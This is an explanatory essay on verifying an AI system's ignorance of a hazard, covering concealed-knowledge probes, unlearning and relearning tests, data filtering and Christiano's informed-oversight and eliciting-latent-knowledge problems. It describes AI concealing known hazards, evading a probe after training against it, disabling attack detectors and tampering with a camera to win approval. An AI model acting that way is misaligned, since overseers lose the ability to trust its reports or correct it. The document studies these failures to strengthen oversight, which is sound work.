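Dingeto's probe compares possible answers to a question. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, do without the comparison and measure whether a model knows a subject at all. They take a question and its answer, for instance about Harry Potter, and make an anonymised copy in which Harry Potter becomes "Alex Ryden" and Hogwarts becomes "Crystal Academy". They run both texts through the model, average the activations over each text, and subtract:

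```
Δv = h(original) − h(anonymised)
```

The two texts have the same grammar, so the subtraction should cancel most of the wording's effect and leave the effect of the real names. If the model knows the subject, the researchers expect the names to shift the activations in a similar direction each time. If it doesn't, they expect the shifts to scatter, a pattern they call activation fragmentation.

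To measure the scatter, Peleg and colleagues divide the questions into ten groups, find the average direction of the shift in each, scale it to length 1 and compare the groups in pairs:

```
F = average of |d_a − d_b|² = 2 − 2 · average of cos(angle between d_a and d_b)
```

F is 0 if all groups point the same way, 1 if they typically differ by 60 degrees, and 2 if they are at right angles.

The researchers tested ten models with 2 to 14 billion weights, using 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about fictional authors invented for another benchmark. The invented authors are a known-ignorant reference, meaning a topic constructed so that models are guaranteed not to know it, and the models answered none of those questions correctly. In all ten models, the shifts were better aligned for Harry Potter than for the invented authors. At the layer where the two subjects differed most, the average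 difference in F was 1.20.

This shows that the models process a famous subject differently from an invented one, but not that they know any particular fact about it. They answered only 4–32% of the Harry Potter questions correctly, and better alignment was not associated with more correct answers. The table lists four of the models, all measured at layer 18.

| Model | Harry Potter questions answered correctly | F, Harry Potter | F, invented authors |
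|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 4% | 0.22 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22% | 0.41 | 1.44 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 31% | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32% | 1.12 | 1.15 |

Gemma-2B answered the fewest questions of the ten models and had the most closely aligned shifts. Qwen2.5-14B answered the most, and its two values hardly differed. The texts also contained the answers, so a model could produce the shift without recalling anything. An overseer who used this method on "valve 7" might therefore learn that the planner is familiar with the valve, but not whether it knows about the leak.

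The choice of names may also explain part of the result. The Harry Potter questions mostly involve the same few characters, so the same replacement, such as "Alex Ryden" for "Harry Potter", occurs repeatedly. The questions about invented authors draw on a pool of 200 people, each with a different replacement. The shifts would therefore probably align better for Harry Potter even in a model with no knowledge of him. A fairer comparison would use an invented novel with its own recurring characters.

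Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that replacing names can create artefacts. They chose similar-looking names to limit these, and repeated the comparison with a second set of Harry Potter questions and with Star Wars. The method distinguished both from the invented authors, but both are famous and have a recurring cast, so neither rules out the two objections. The researchers call for tests on graded levels of knowledge and on technical subjects. An overseer would need those tests before using the method at a plant.

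Choosing the layer is also difficult. For their main result, the researchers chose the layer that best separated the known subject from the unknown one. An overseer can't do this, because it is trying to find out whether the planner knows the subject. By another of their measures, at layer 18, two of the ten models appeared more familiar with the invented authors than with Harry Potter.

They answer that no search is necessary, because a layer 80% of the way through the network works for every model. In a new run on nine models, a depth chosen using eight of them always gave the right direction in the ninth. But the gap in F was smaller, at 3.0 standard deviations for the fixed depth compared with 18.9 for the best layers in the original run. In another check on nine models, which varied the number of groups, the gap at their usual ten groups was only 0.74 standard deviations, which could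 be due to chance. A reading from a single planner would probably be less clear than the main result suggests.

### What a silent probe leaves open

A layer that works for one method may not work for another. In Dingeto's main model, recognition peaked at layer 24 of 43, a little over halfway through. In the early and late layers, it was no better than for questions whose answers the model did not know. An overseer who followed the 80% rule with Dingeto's probe might conclude that a model was ignorant when it was concealing the answer.

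Other technical choices matter as much. Reading the first word fragment of each option instead of the last lowered the main model's score from 85% to 53%. In Gemma-3, a few very large activations drowned out the rest, and Dingeto raised the score from 39% to 74% by rescaling the activations. A score of 39% is within the range for questions whose answers models don't know, so without the rescaling Gemma-3 would have looked ignorant.

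A probe can also detect the wrong feature. Dingeto cites Farquhar and colleagues' *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), which questions whether methods that search activations without labelled examples find knowledge or just whatever stands out most in the text. He replies that his probe compares the options within one question, so it detects which option the model treats as correct. This helps, but the correct option may also stand out for another reason. If the log mentions valve 7 more often than the other valves because of a repainting job, the probe may pick valve 7 whether or not the planner knows of a leak.

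*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measures how much such clues contribute. Models had to judge whether a statement was valid given a premise. A probe with access only to the statement had an AUC of 0.82, because false statements often sound less plausible. With the premise, the AUC was 0.96. When the false statements used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", the AUC fell to 0.59 without the premise but only to 0.92 with it. The overseer can apply the same control by running two copies of the planner on logs that differ only in whether valve 7 or valve 9 leaks. If the valve the probe identifies changes with the log, prominence cannot explain the reading.

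The same experiment shows that a network can compute information and fail to use it. On trials where the model's own answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, the probe was right 89.8% of the time. A positive reading at the plant would therefore not prove concealment. The planner may have computed that the gas and the weld were in the same place, then written a plan without using that information. The overseer would know that the information had reached the layer being probed, but would need other evidence that the planner used it.

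Conversely, a probe can miss knowledge stored in the weights, because activations contain only what the network computes for the current input. If the overseer's question does not cause the planner to retrieve what it learned in training about the fumes from a heated gasket, the probe may find nothing. That result shows only that the fact was not active in response to this question. A developer who claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge needs more evidence than that.

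The overseer must also know roughly what to look for. One version of the Concealed Information Test is for examiners who don't know the true detail. Ben-Shakhar reports that the Japanese police use it to find things such as a missing murder weapon, by going through the possible locations and noting where the suspect responds. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues, 2024), a dot moved across a map while sensors recorded the breathing and skin response of 81 participants. Only those whom the researchers had told the location of a planned attack responded as the dot passed it.

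At the plant, the overseer could likewise go through every valve on the equipment list without knowing which one leaks. But a long list makes false alarms likely. If each of 200 valves has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the search will wrongly flag at least one valve in 87% of planners that know of no leak. The search also covers only what is on the list, so it would miss a pressure fault if the overseer had thought only of leaks.

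Dingeto offers a partial solution for questions without a list of options. He samples many answers from the model, both with and without pressure to conceal, and uses them as the candidates. On an honest model, the probe picked the correct candidate 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance. The overseer no longer has to supply the answer but still has to ask the right question, and the model has to produce the correct answer in at least one sample.

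A negative probe result is stronger evidence if the overseer has shown that the same probe finds similar facts in the same planner. Suppose the overseer gives 20 copies of the planner a log with a leak at valve 9, instructs them to hide it, and finds that the probe detects the leak in 18. If the probe also flags 5% of copies whose log contains no leak, a negative result for valve 7 would lower the probability of concealment from 9.1% to about 1%. With only 20 copies, however, the true detection rate could be as low as 68%, at 95% confidence, which would make the probability about 3%.

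The calculation also assumes that the original planner would hide a leak in the same way as the copies, but a planner acting on its own reasons might not. Dingeto limits his claims to models not trained against the probe, because such training can defeat it. One model trained this way scored 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must still have had the answers even though the probe could no longer find them.

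## Knowledge never learned, removed or suppressed

Suppose a developer claims that the planner does not know the wiring of the plant's gas alarms, and the planner does fail every question about it. The wiring could be in any of three states:

- **Never learned:** nothing in the training data could have taught the planner the wiring.
- **Removed:** the planner learned the wiring from a service manual, and unlearning then erased it from the weights.
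- **Suppressed:** the planner learned the wiring and its weights still contain it, but ordinary questions no longer bring it out.

A planner that cannot retrieve its knowledge of the wiring is unaware of the wiring, so suppression does not imply concealment. But suppression would undermine the developer's claim, because somebody might restore the knowledge.

Complete training records could show that the planner never learned the wiring. Distinguishing removal from suppression is harder, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition. They take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the model's weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

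```
I(U(θ); Y) = 0
```

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition means that if the true answer had been 1949, and the training text had reflected that, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. If the model has only suppressed the fact, they would be. Nobody can check this directly for a real model, so researchers compare it with models that certainly lack the information.

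### A model that never saw the information

The ideal comparison is a second model trained from scratch on the same data without the alarm manual. If the unlearned planner behaves like this model on every test, including after further training, unlearning has worked. The second model need not score zero on questions about the manual, because, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out, a retrained model may get some of the missing examples right by generalising. For example, a planner that has read about other alarms might guess some of the wiring, and the unlearned planner does not have to do worse than that.

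Such a model is rarely available. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, note that retraining is expensive, that testers may not have the original data, and that a model's behaviour can be hard to trace to particular documents.

Researchers can substitute an invented subject for a real hazard. They teach a model facts about people who don't exist, make it unlearn some of those facts, and compare it with a copy that never saw the facts it unlearned. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did this with Llama 2, then trained the unlearned models on the missing facts again. Models unlearned by several existing methods quickly recovered the facts. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but still did not match the copy that never saw them.

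### Filtering the training data

Another substitute is a model whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted to keep the models from learning knowledge related to biological threats, and they measured that knowledge with a public set of questions that serve as a harmless proxy.

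Their filter has two stages. A program first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist. A small language model then selects which flagged documents to exclude. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For their strongest filter, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. This also removed some harmless biology documents.

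The models trained on what remained, about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), with no measurable loss of general ability. The original test questions could overstate what the models knew, because choosing the longest of the four options gave the right answer 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model rates each answer separately. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

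The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of a subject. The unrelated articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the subject, so those models must have kept much of their knowledge of it.

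The filtered models could still use information about a subject they had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied text.

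O'Brien and colleagues describe their tests as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run many more. They think an attacker may find it harder to obtain good training data than to run more steps.

Later work with smaller models suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases within them. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the word-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Restoring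 medical ability took 13 times as much training text for the word-filtered model as for a model that had unlearned medicine.

The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. A probe on their activations distinguished medical from non-medical words nearly as well as it did in an unfiltered model, but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. An overseer therefore cannot conclude that the planner knows how alarms are wired just because a probe shows that it recognises "alarm wiring" as a topic.

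Filtering also has practical limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. It adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

### The relearning test

If no filtered model is available, testers can train the unlearned model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns. Because training on the missing facts may simply teach them again, Deeb and Roger train on some of the facts and test on others:

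1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that give no help in guessing one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into a training group and a test group.
4. Train the unlearned model on the training group.
5. Ask it about the test group, and compare its accuracy with that of the original model after the same training.

Training the model on the first group can undo a general tendency to withhold this kind of fact, but should not teach it the facts in the second group. If accuracy on the second group rises sharply, the weights probably still held those facts.

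Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in the original training, such as the years of historical events, retraining restored at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. The years came back even when unlearning was so aggressive that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%.

They also checked whether the test could detect knowledge that was certainly present. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining the model on some of these birthdays raised its accuracy on the others to 83%.

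For invented birthdays, however, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35% when unlearning could change the whole model, so they may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief extra round of training are easier to erase than facts learned in the original training. Tests on invented subjects may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

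### A worked example

Suppose the planner learned 785 facts from alarm manuals and has since unlearned them. Testers retrain it on 628 of the facts and ask it multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about the other 157. They do the same with the original planner and with a known-ignorant reference, here a planner trained on the same data without the manuals. The percentages are invented.

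| Model | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 90% | 92% |
| Unlearned planner | 27% | 76% |
| Known-ignorant reference | 25% | 31% |

The reference improves slightly, perhaps because it gets used to the style of the questions. Taking this into account, the share of the knowledge that the unlearned planner retained is

```
(76 − 31) / (92 − 31) = 74%
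```

The model scores as if it had retained 74% of the facts and matched the reference on the rest. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 76/92, or 83%, but even the reference scores 34% on that measure.

The rise in accuracy is also a poor measure. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that rises are hard to compare when models start from different levels, and recommends comparing accuracy after retraining instead. A planner that went from 60% to 80% would show a much smaller rise than the one in the table, but would have retained more knowledge.

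Now suppose the unlearned planner had scored only 33% after retraining, two points above the reference. With 157 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the planner could still have up to about 20% of the knowledge. With ten times as many questions and the same scores, that upper limit would be about 9%.

### Why relearning speed is weak evidence

Some tests instead count how many training steps a model needs to regain the missing facts themselves. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a secret, then trained it on the secret again. The secret returned in one to three steps, depending on the edit, compared with two for the unedited model. A probe could read the secret from the edited model all along, so both methods indicate that it was still there. The comparison did not include a model that had never seen the secret,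 so the step counts don't show how much of the speed came from what the model already knew.

Even comparing a model's learning speed with that of an ignorant model may not show whether it has the knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that learning speed can change while knowledge stays the same. A network's weights can usually be rewritten in many ways that keep its answers identical but change how it responds to training. When they rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models in this way, a filtered model learned about as much as an unfiltered one in the same number of steps. An unfiltered model, rewritten differently, became slower than a filtered one. The training runs were much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues', and the results don't show that the filtered models had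 the missing knowledge. But they weaken the argument that a model must be ignorant because it learns slowly.

Rosati and colleagues also describe a model with a single weight, w, which is also its output. Suppose w starts at 0 and the model trains once on a secret number y, which is either 1 or −1. If each training step moves w 10% of the way to its target, w becomes 0.1y. The model then trains for 50 steps on harmless examples whose target is 0, and w shrinks to about 0.0005y. The output is practically zero, but the sign of w still reveals the secret. If the model then trains on the secret again, w needs 22 steps to come within 0.1 of y, the same number as in a model that never trained on it. A test of relearning speed would therefore wrongly suggest that the first model had lost the secret.

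The opposite mistake is possible too. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that contains no information about the answers but learns them in one step. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering the documents and also suppressing a subject during the original training makes the subject harder to teach later than filtering alone does.

Deeb and Roger's test is less exposed to these problems because it measures accuracy on facts that the retraining did not include. A model should not be able to learn those facts from the retraining, no matter how quickly it learns. If accuracy stays low, however, the suppression may have survived the retraining.

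### When the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some tests of unlearning teach a model the knowledge they are meant to recover. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before a common benchmark of questions about invented authors, so it could not have known about those authors. After they trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on other questions from the same set rose significantly, although facts about one invented person should reveal nothing about another. The questions must have contained patterns that helped the model guess.

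This is why the worked example retrains the reference as well. Deeb and Roger ran this control for the invented birthdays, and a model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2%. They could not do the same for historical dates, which Llama 3 already knew, so some of the recovery they report for those dates could be new learning, though probably not most of it. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an unlearned model whose accuracy on one subject rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five examples from outside the removed material. The original model had scored 64.4%, and five examples can hardly have taught the unlearned model the answers to hundreds of questions.

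Prompts can supply answers too. Some attacks use a computer search to find a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of a test with 1,300 four-option questions would take about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them. They also used a model that had memorised the test to prepare a string, which raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

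A model's score also depends on the form of the question. With one such string, a model scored 53.9% when the researchers looked only at which letter it preferred, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. For the alarm wiring, the second result would matter more, because somebody trying to disable an alarm needs the instructions. Retraining also tended to need fewer examples when they had the same format as the material used for unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly identifies syntax as a hidden cause of unlearning failures.

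Feng and colleagues propose that tests should add as little information as possible and should reflect how people will use the model. They make three recommendations:

- Testers should disclose how much information a test may add and keep to that limit.
- They should report results for several question formats.
- They should check whether a short prompt can make the model reproduce a removed text exactly. If it can, unlearning has failed, but if it can't, the result is inconclusive.

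### Harmless retraining

Training a model on unrelated material reduces the risk of teaching it the answers. Hu and colleagues provide three grades of training material, from text related to the missing subject to meaningless Latin filler. If a model regains detailed knowledge after training on the filler, the filler cannot have supplied it.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took models with three billion weights that had unlearned facts about celebrities and trained them on 1,000 examples of ordinary instructions. The models answered none of the test questions correctly before this training and 13–64% afterwards, depending on the model and the unlearning method. Yang and colleagues conclude that most methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

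However, only two of the 14 results were above 33%, which the researchers treat as the level expected by chance. One exceeded it by three points, and the other, from a Qwen model, reached 64%. A model that had lost the facts and began to guess after the extra training might do as well as most of these. When Yang and colleagues retrained models on a small part of the removed facts, the models often recovered much more of the rest, up to 76%.

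They also looked for a cause inside the models. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on the probability of the right answer. A neuron supports the answer if the result is positive and opposes it if negative. After unlearning with existing methods, most of the support remained while the opposition grew, as one would expect from suppression. When Yang and colleagues limited the growth of opposition during unlearning, the models generally recovered less after retraining.

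### Why probes and retraining can disagree

Using a probe, Dingeto found little sign of knowledge after unlearning, whereas Deeb and Roger recovered most of the unlearned knowledge by retraining. Both findings can be correct, because a probe measures only what the network computes for the question asked, while retraining tests whether the weights contain information that could become accessible if they were changed. Deeb and Roger also mention unlearned models from which the right prompts can still extract the knowledge even though probes fail to detect it.

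The table compares a probe's reading of an unlearned model with the result of the relearning test on facts left out of the retraining.

| Probe | Accuracy after retraining | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the answers | Well above the reference | Suppressed. The model computes the answers but doesn't give them. |
| Finds nothing | Well above the reference | Suppressed. The weights hold the answers, but the model no longer computes them in a readable form. |
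| Finds nothing | Same as the reference | Never learned, removed, or suppressed too well for either test. |
| Finds the answers | Same as the reference | Unclear. The probe may be detecting something else, or the retraining may have failed to undo the suppression. |

The second row describes the apparent conflict. The probe is evidence that the model was not using the knowledge, and retraining shows that the knowledge can still be extracted.

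Some internal measurements give some indication of how recoverable knowledge is. Peleg and colleagues measured activation fragmentation in about 45 combinations of model, subject and unlearning method. The more fragmented the activations were, the less knowledge returned when they put examples in the prompt. The correlation was only moderate (−0.51), and its direction depended on the kind of attack, so an overseer could not use this measurement in place of retraining.

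The third row is what a developer hopes for, but it does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger expect that if a network hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. Training records could still show that the model never learned the subject, but only if the filter caught everything, because a model can learn from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the few French phrases in them.

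## What an overseer with more information can infer

Training records cannot settle whether the planner knew of a leak that began last week. The overseer can look for other evidence because it knows the true state of valve 7, which the planner may not. It can record which clues reached the planner and find out what an informed planner would have done.

### How each advantage helps

A plan without a gas warning looks normal to someone who doesn't know about the leak. An overseer who knows about it can recognise the omission as an error and look for other errors that a planner unaware of the leak would make, such as sending the crew's only gas detector to another bay. Several such errors make it unlikely that the planner knew about the leak and merely forgot to mention it, though a planner determined to hide the leak could make them all on purpose.

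The record of clues helps with that possibility. In the earlier worked example, repeated questions could not lower the probability of concealment below 9.1%, because the overseer started with a 50% probability that the planner knew about the leak. If the record shows that no leak report, gas reading or repair order reached the planner, the overseer might start at 2% instead, and the same formula gives a 0.2% probability of concealment. The record is useful even if the planner is dishonest, but it has to be complete. A planner that can search the web, exchange messages with other agents or keep notes between jobs may have learned of the leak in a way that nobody logged.

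The one-clue comparison shows the overseer what an informed planner would have done. If the results are the same as in the earlier example, the original planner's decision to weld lowers the probability that it knew about the leak from 2% to 0.3%, provided the planner would not have hidden it.

### The one case that allows a proof

An overseer can prove that a system does not know of a hazard if the hazard is statistically independent of everything the system has received. Suppose that pump bay C has eight valves. After the planner's training has ended, engineers roll an eight-sided die and open a small leak at the valve with that number. Only the overseer sees the die. Let

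- X be the number of the leaking valve,
- S be everything the planner has to work with, meaning its weights and all its input, and
- A be anything the planner computes or produces, such as an answer, a plan or its activations.

Apart from chance, A can depend on X only through S. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

```
I(X; A) ≤ I(X; S)
```

where I is mutual information, the measure that Deeb and Roger used to define the removal of a fact. Processing cannot add information about the leak that the planner's weights and input lack. The engineers rolled the die after training and nothing about the result entered the input, so I(X; S) = 0. It follows that I(X; A) = 0 as well. If A is the planner's guess, its chance of being right is

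```
P(A = X) = Σ over valves v of P(A = v) · P(X = v)
         = 1/8 · Σ over valves v of P(A = v)
         = 1/8
```

The planner does equally well whether it always picks valve 1 or reasons for a week. Its intelligence and honesty make no difference, and no probe or further elicitation could find the answer, because the planner does not contain it. Even if the planner correctly names valve 7, it has only guessed.

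The proof rules out knowledge, and therefore concealment, but it does not show that the planner is fully unaware of the hazard. The planner may suspect that one of the eight valves is leaking, or may be wrongly convinced that it is valve 3.

An overseer can easily break the independence by accident, because a question that names valve 7 is a clue. "Which of the eight valves is leaking?" contains no clue. The overseer can also test the isolation by repeating the experiment. In 80 rolls, an isolated planner should be right about ten times. It would reach 20 by luck well under 1% of the time, so a planner that scores 20 has almost certainly received a clue. A score near ten is less conclusive, since a planner that knew the answers could answer wrong on purpose.

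### What a temperature reading changes

Gas that escapes under pressure usually cools as it expands, so a leak can chill the pipe around it. Suppose that valve 7 has a thermometer, and that the planner sees whether the reading is cold or normal. The reading is cold 90% of the time if valve 7 leaks and 10% of the time if another valve does. A planner that understands this can now do better than one in eight:

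| What the planner receives | Probability that valve 7 leaks | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Cold | 56% | 56% |
| Normal | 1.6% | 14% |

Averaged over all outcomes of the die, the best guess is right 22.5% of the time. The reading carries about 0.25 bits, while identifying one valve out of eight with certainty takes 3 bits. The overseer can therefore still prove that the planner could not be sure which valve was leaking. But it can no longer prove that the planner had no reason to suspect valve 7, and suspicion is enough to make a careful planner test the air.

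Real valves leak because of wear, age, pressure and poor installation, and a planner with general engineering knowledge can use each of these to infer which valves are more likely to leak. If an equipment list shows that valve 7 opens 100 times a day and the other seven open 10 times each, and if the chance of a leak is proportional to use, then 59% of leaks will be in valve 7. The planner can infer this even though the list doesn't mention a leak. Filtering the training data would not help much, because a developer would have to remove the ordinary physics and engineering that make the planner useful. Full isolation is therefore realistic mainly for facts that somebody chose at random, such as a password or a test leak.

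### The informed oversight problem

A record of the planner's input also doesn't show what the planner worked out from it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this difficulty in 2016 as the informed oversight problem and restated it in 2019. The problem is how an overseer who trains an AI by rating its actions can learn everything the AI knows about whether an action is good.

In Christiano's earlier example, an AI is asked to produce original art. It could copy an obscure existing work, and an overseer unfamiliar with that work would give it full marks. Making the overseer more intelligent does not solve the problem, because the overseer might still have to search a whole library for the source, which the AI can already identify.

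In the 2019 example, an AI defends a computer network. The overseer rewards it when no attack seems to have succeeded, so the AI looks for actions that will make the overseer believe none has. Disabling whatever would have revealed an attack can work just as well as stopping the attack. The overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and still not notice, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits can do serious damage.

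Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. An agent produces an output y, whose true value to the overseer is U(y), and receives a reward B(y), the overseer's estimate of that value. If the agent cannot estimate the value any better, it maximizes its reward by doing what the overseer wants. But while choosing y, the agent may have thoughts that never occur to the overseer, even if the overseer is more intelligent. For example, an agent that has solved a Sudoku puzzle might submit only part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but may find a different solution and be unable to tell whether the agent's part belongs to a valid one.

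In the Sudoku case, the agent can settle the matter by showing the rest of its solution. But in another of Arbital's examples, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A comment on the page points out that somebody can prove a picture is bad by extracting the message, but no short proof shows that a picture is clean. Similarly, the planner could prove that it knows of the leak by naming valve 7 and the technician who reported it, but nothing it could write would prove that it doesn't know.

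An overseer can thus start with more information and lose its advantage once the system begins to reason. At the plant, the overseer knows about valve 7 and the planner does not. But the planner may compare thousands of schedules and notice that closing two other valves together would burst a pipe. Training has the same effect over a longer period, because adjusting the weights until the AI acts well gives it many ways of reasoning about the world. Christiano observes that an overseer with access to the same training data is not guaranteed to learn as much from it.

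### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, questioned in an online exchange with Christiano whether this was a serious problem. Dai asked why the overseer couldn't simply give an action a low rating if it cannot see why the action is good. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an AI that never took them would fall behind AIs that did. The overseer also cannot sort actions neatly into those it understands and those it doesn't, since almost any action has some consequences it understands and some it doesn't. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he illustrates the choice with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and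 permanently give up a large range of things AI could do.

Dai also suggested that the AI could explain its reasons. Christiano replied that an overseer sometimes needs the reasons against an action. A second AI could argue against it, but whether such a debate would work was an open question. The AI might also have learned complicated patterns from its training data that no short explanation could convey.

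Christiano had accepted that overseers need reasoning of the form "this kind of thing has worked before", and that the danger returns when they use it. Dai objected that people run the same risk without any AI, which is harder to answer than Dai's other objections. An administrator with a faulty attack detector might try several defences, find that one of them stops the alerts, and adopt it everywhere. This seems right, but the risk is greater with an AI. The administrator would find such a defence by bad luck, whereas an AI that searches for whatever stops the alerts is likely to find it.

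Dai also worried that an overseer would have to reverse-engineer the whole model, which might be too slow to compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano thought the overseer would need to understand only what knowledge the model contains. He gave the example of linear regression, a standard method of fitting a formula to data. A linear regression model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though running the regression is much easier than working out the formula by hand. The overseer at the plant has an even easier task because it is asking about only one leak.

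### What it means to know everything a system knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define when one party is better informed than another. Requiring the better-informed party to estimate every quantity more accurately would be too strict, because learning something true can make an estimate worse. For example, someone who reads that valve 7 passed last year's inspection will think a leak less likely, even if the valve is leaking now.

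He therefore defines the relation from the point of view of a third party, here called the judge. The overseer's beliefs epistemically dominate the system's beliefs, according to the judge, if

```
E[ X | Φ(E1, E2) ] = E[ E1(X) | Φ(E1, E2) ]
```

- E stands for the judge's expectations, E1 for the overseer's and E2 for the system's.
- X is any quantity with fixed limits, such as one that is 1 if valve 7 leaks and 0 if it does not.
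- Φ(E1, E2) is any simple piece of information about what the overseer and the system believe.

The equation must hold for every X and every suitable Φ, so the judge always adopts the overseer's estimate, whatever it learns about the system's. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a second leak at 5%, and the planner acts as though it were 60%. If the plant's safety board hears both figures and stays at 5%, the case is consistent with dominance. If the board moves towards 60%, it thinks the planner may have noticed something the overseer missed.

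To apply this definition, the judge needs to know what the system believes, and asking the system would miss anything it hides. Christiano's definition covers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation. One might infer a chess program's beliefs from its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Or one might examine how a program's output depends on the facts. A program that outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, in some sense knows that the number is prime. A method is reasonable if it doesn't itself work out the facts it credits the system with knowing. A program that answers "yes" to everything does not know that valve 7 leaks, even though it answers correctly when asked whether the valve leaks.

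No fixed overseer could dominate every possible system, because there is always a more sophisticated system. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, one for each system and only slightly more powerful than it. He calls the family ascription universal if each overseer dominates its system under every reasonable method of ascription. In practical versions, the overseer may also use the system's weights and activations as hints. He suggests candidates such as debates between AIs with a human judge, but thinks none of the practical candidates is plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

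Some knowledge would be hard for the overseer to recognize because of its form. A program that simulates a room atom by atom may imply a great deal about the people in the room without representing any of them as a person. Likewise, a planner that simulated the movement of gas through bay C could contain the leak only as a pattern of gas concentrations, and the overseer would have to work out that this pattern meant "valve 7 leaks".

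Two problems limit the definition's use for verifying ignorance. First, the overseer must know every fact the judge knows, including trivial ones. A reader of the post pointed out that if the judge has just thought of a random number, the overseer cannot estimate it correctly, so the equation fails. Christiano would prefer a definition that does not depend on a judge, but did not have one. Second, he warns that the equation becomes difficult to apply when X concerns the behaviour of the overseer or the system, as it does when X is whether the planner knew of the leak.

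Dominance would help more with hazards the overseer does not know about. If an overseer that dominated the planner saw nothing wrong with a plan, the board would have no reason to think that the planner had noticed a danger and concealed it.

### When the system may know more

At valve 7, the overseer knows the truth and wants to find out what the planner knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider the reverse situation, in which the AI may know the truth and the overseer wants to learn it. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI carries out a sequence that they would approve. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and make the camera show a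 diamond anyway.

People may be unable to tell from the video whether the camera has been tampered with. But the AI must somehow have taken the tampering into account to predict what the camera would show afterwards. So the researchers propose adding a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the AI's internal computations. They would train it on simple cases where people are certain of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases people cannot follow.

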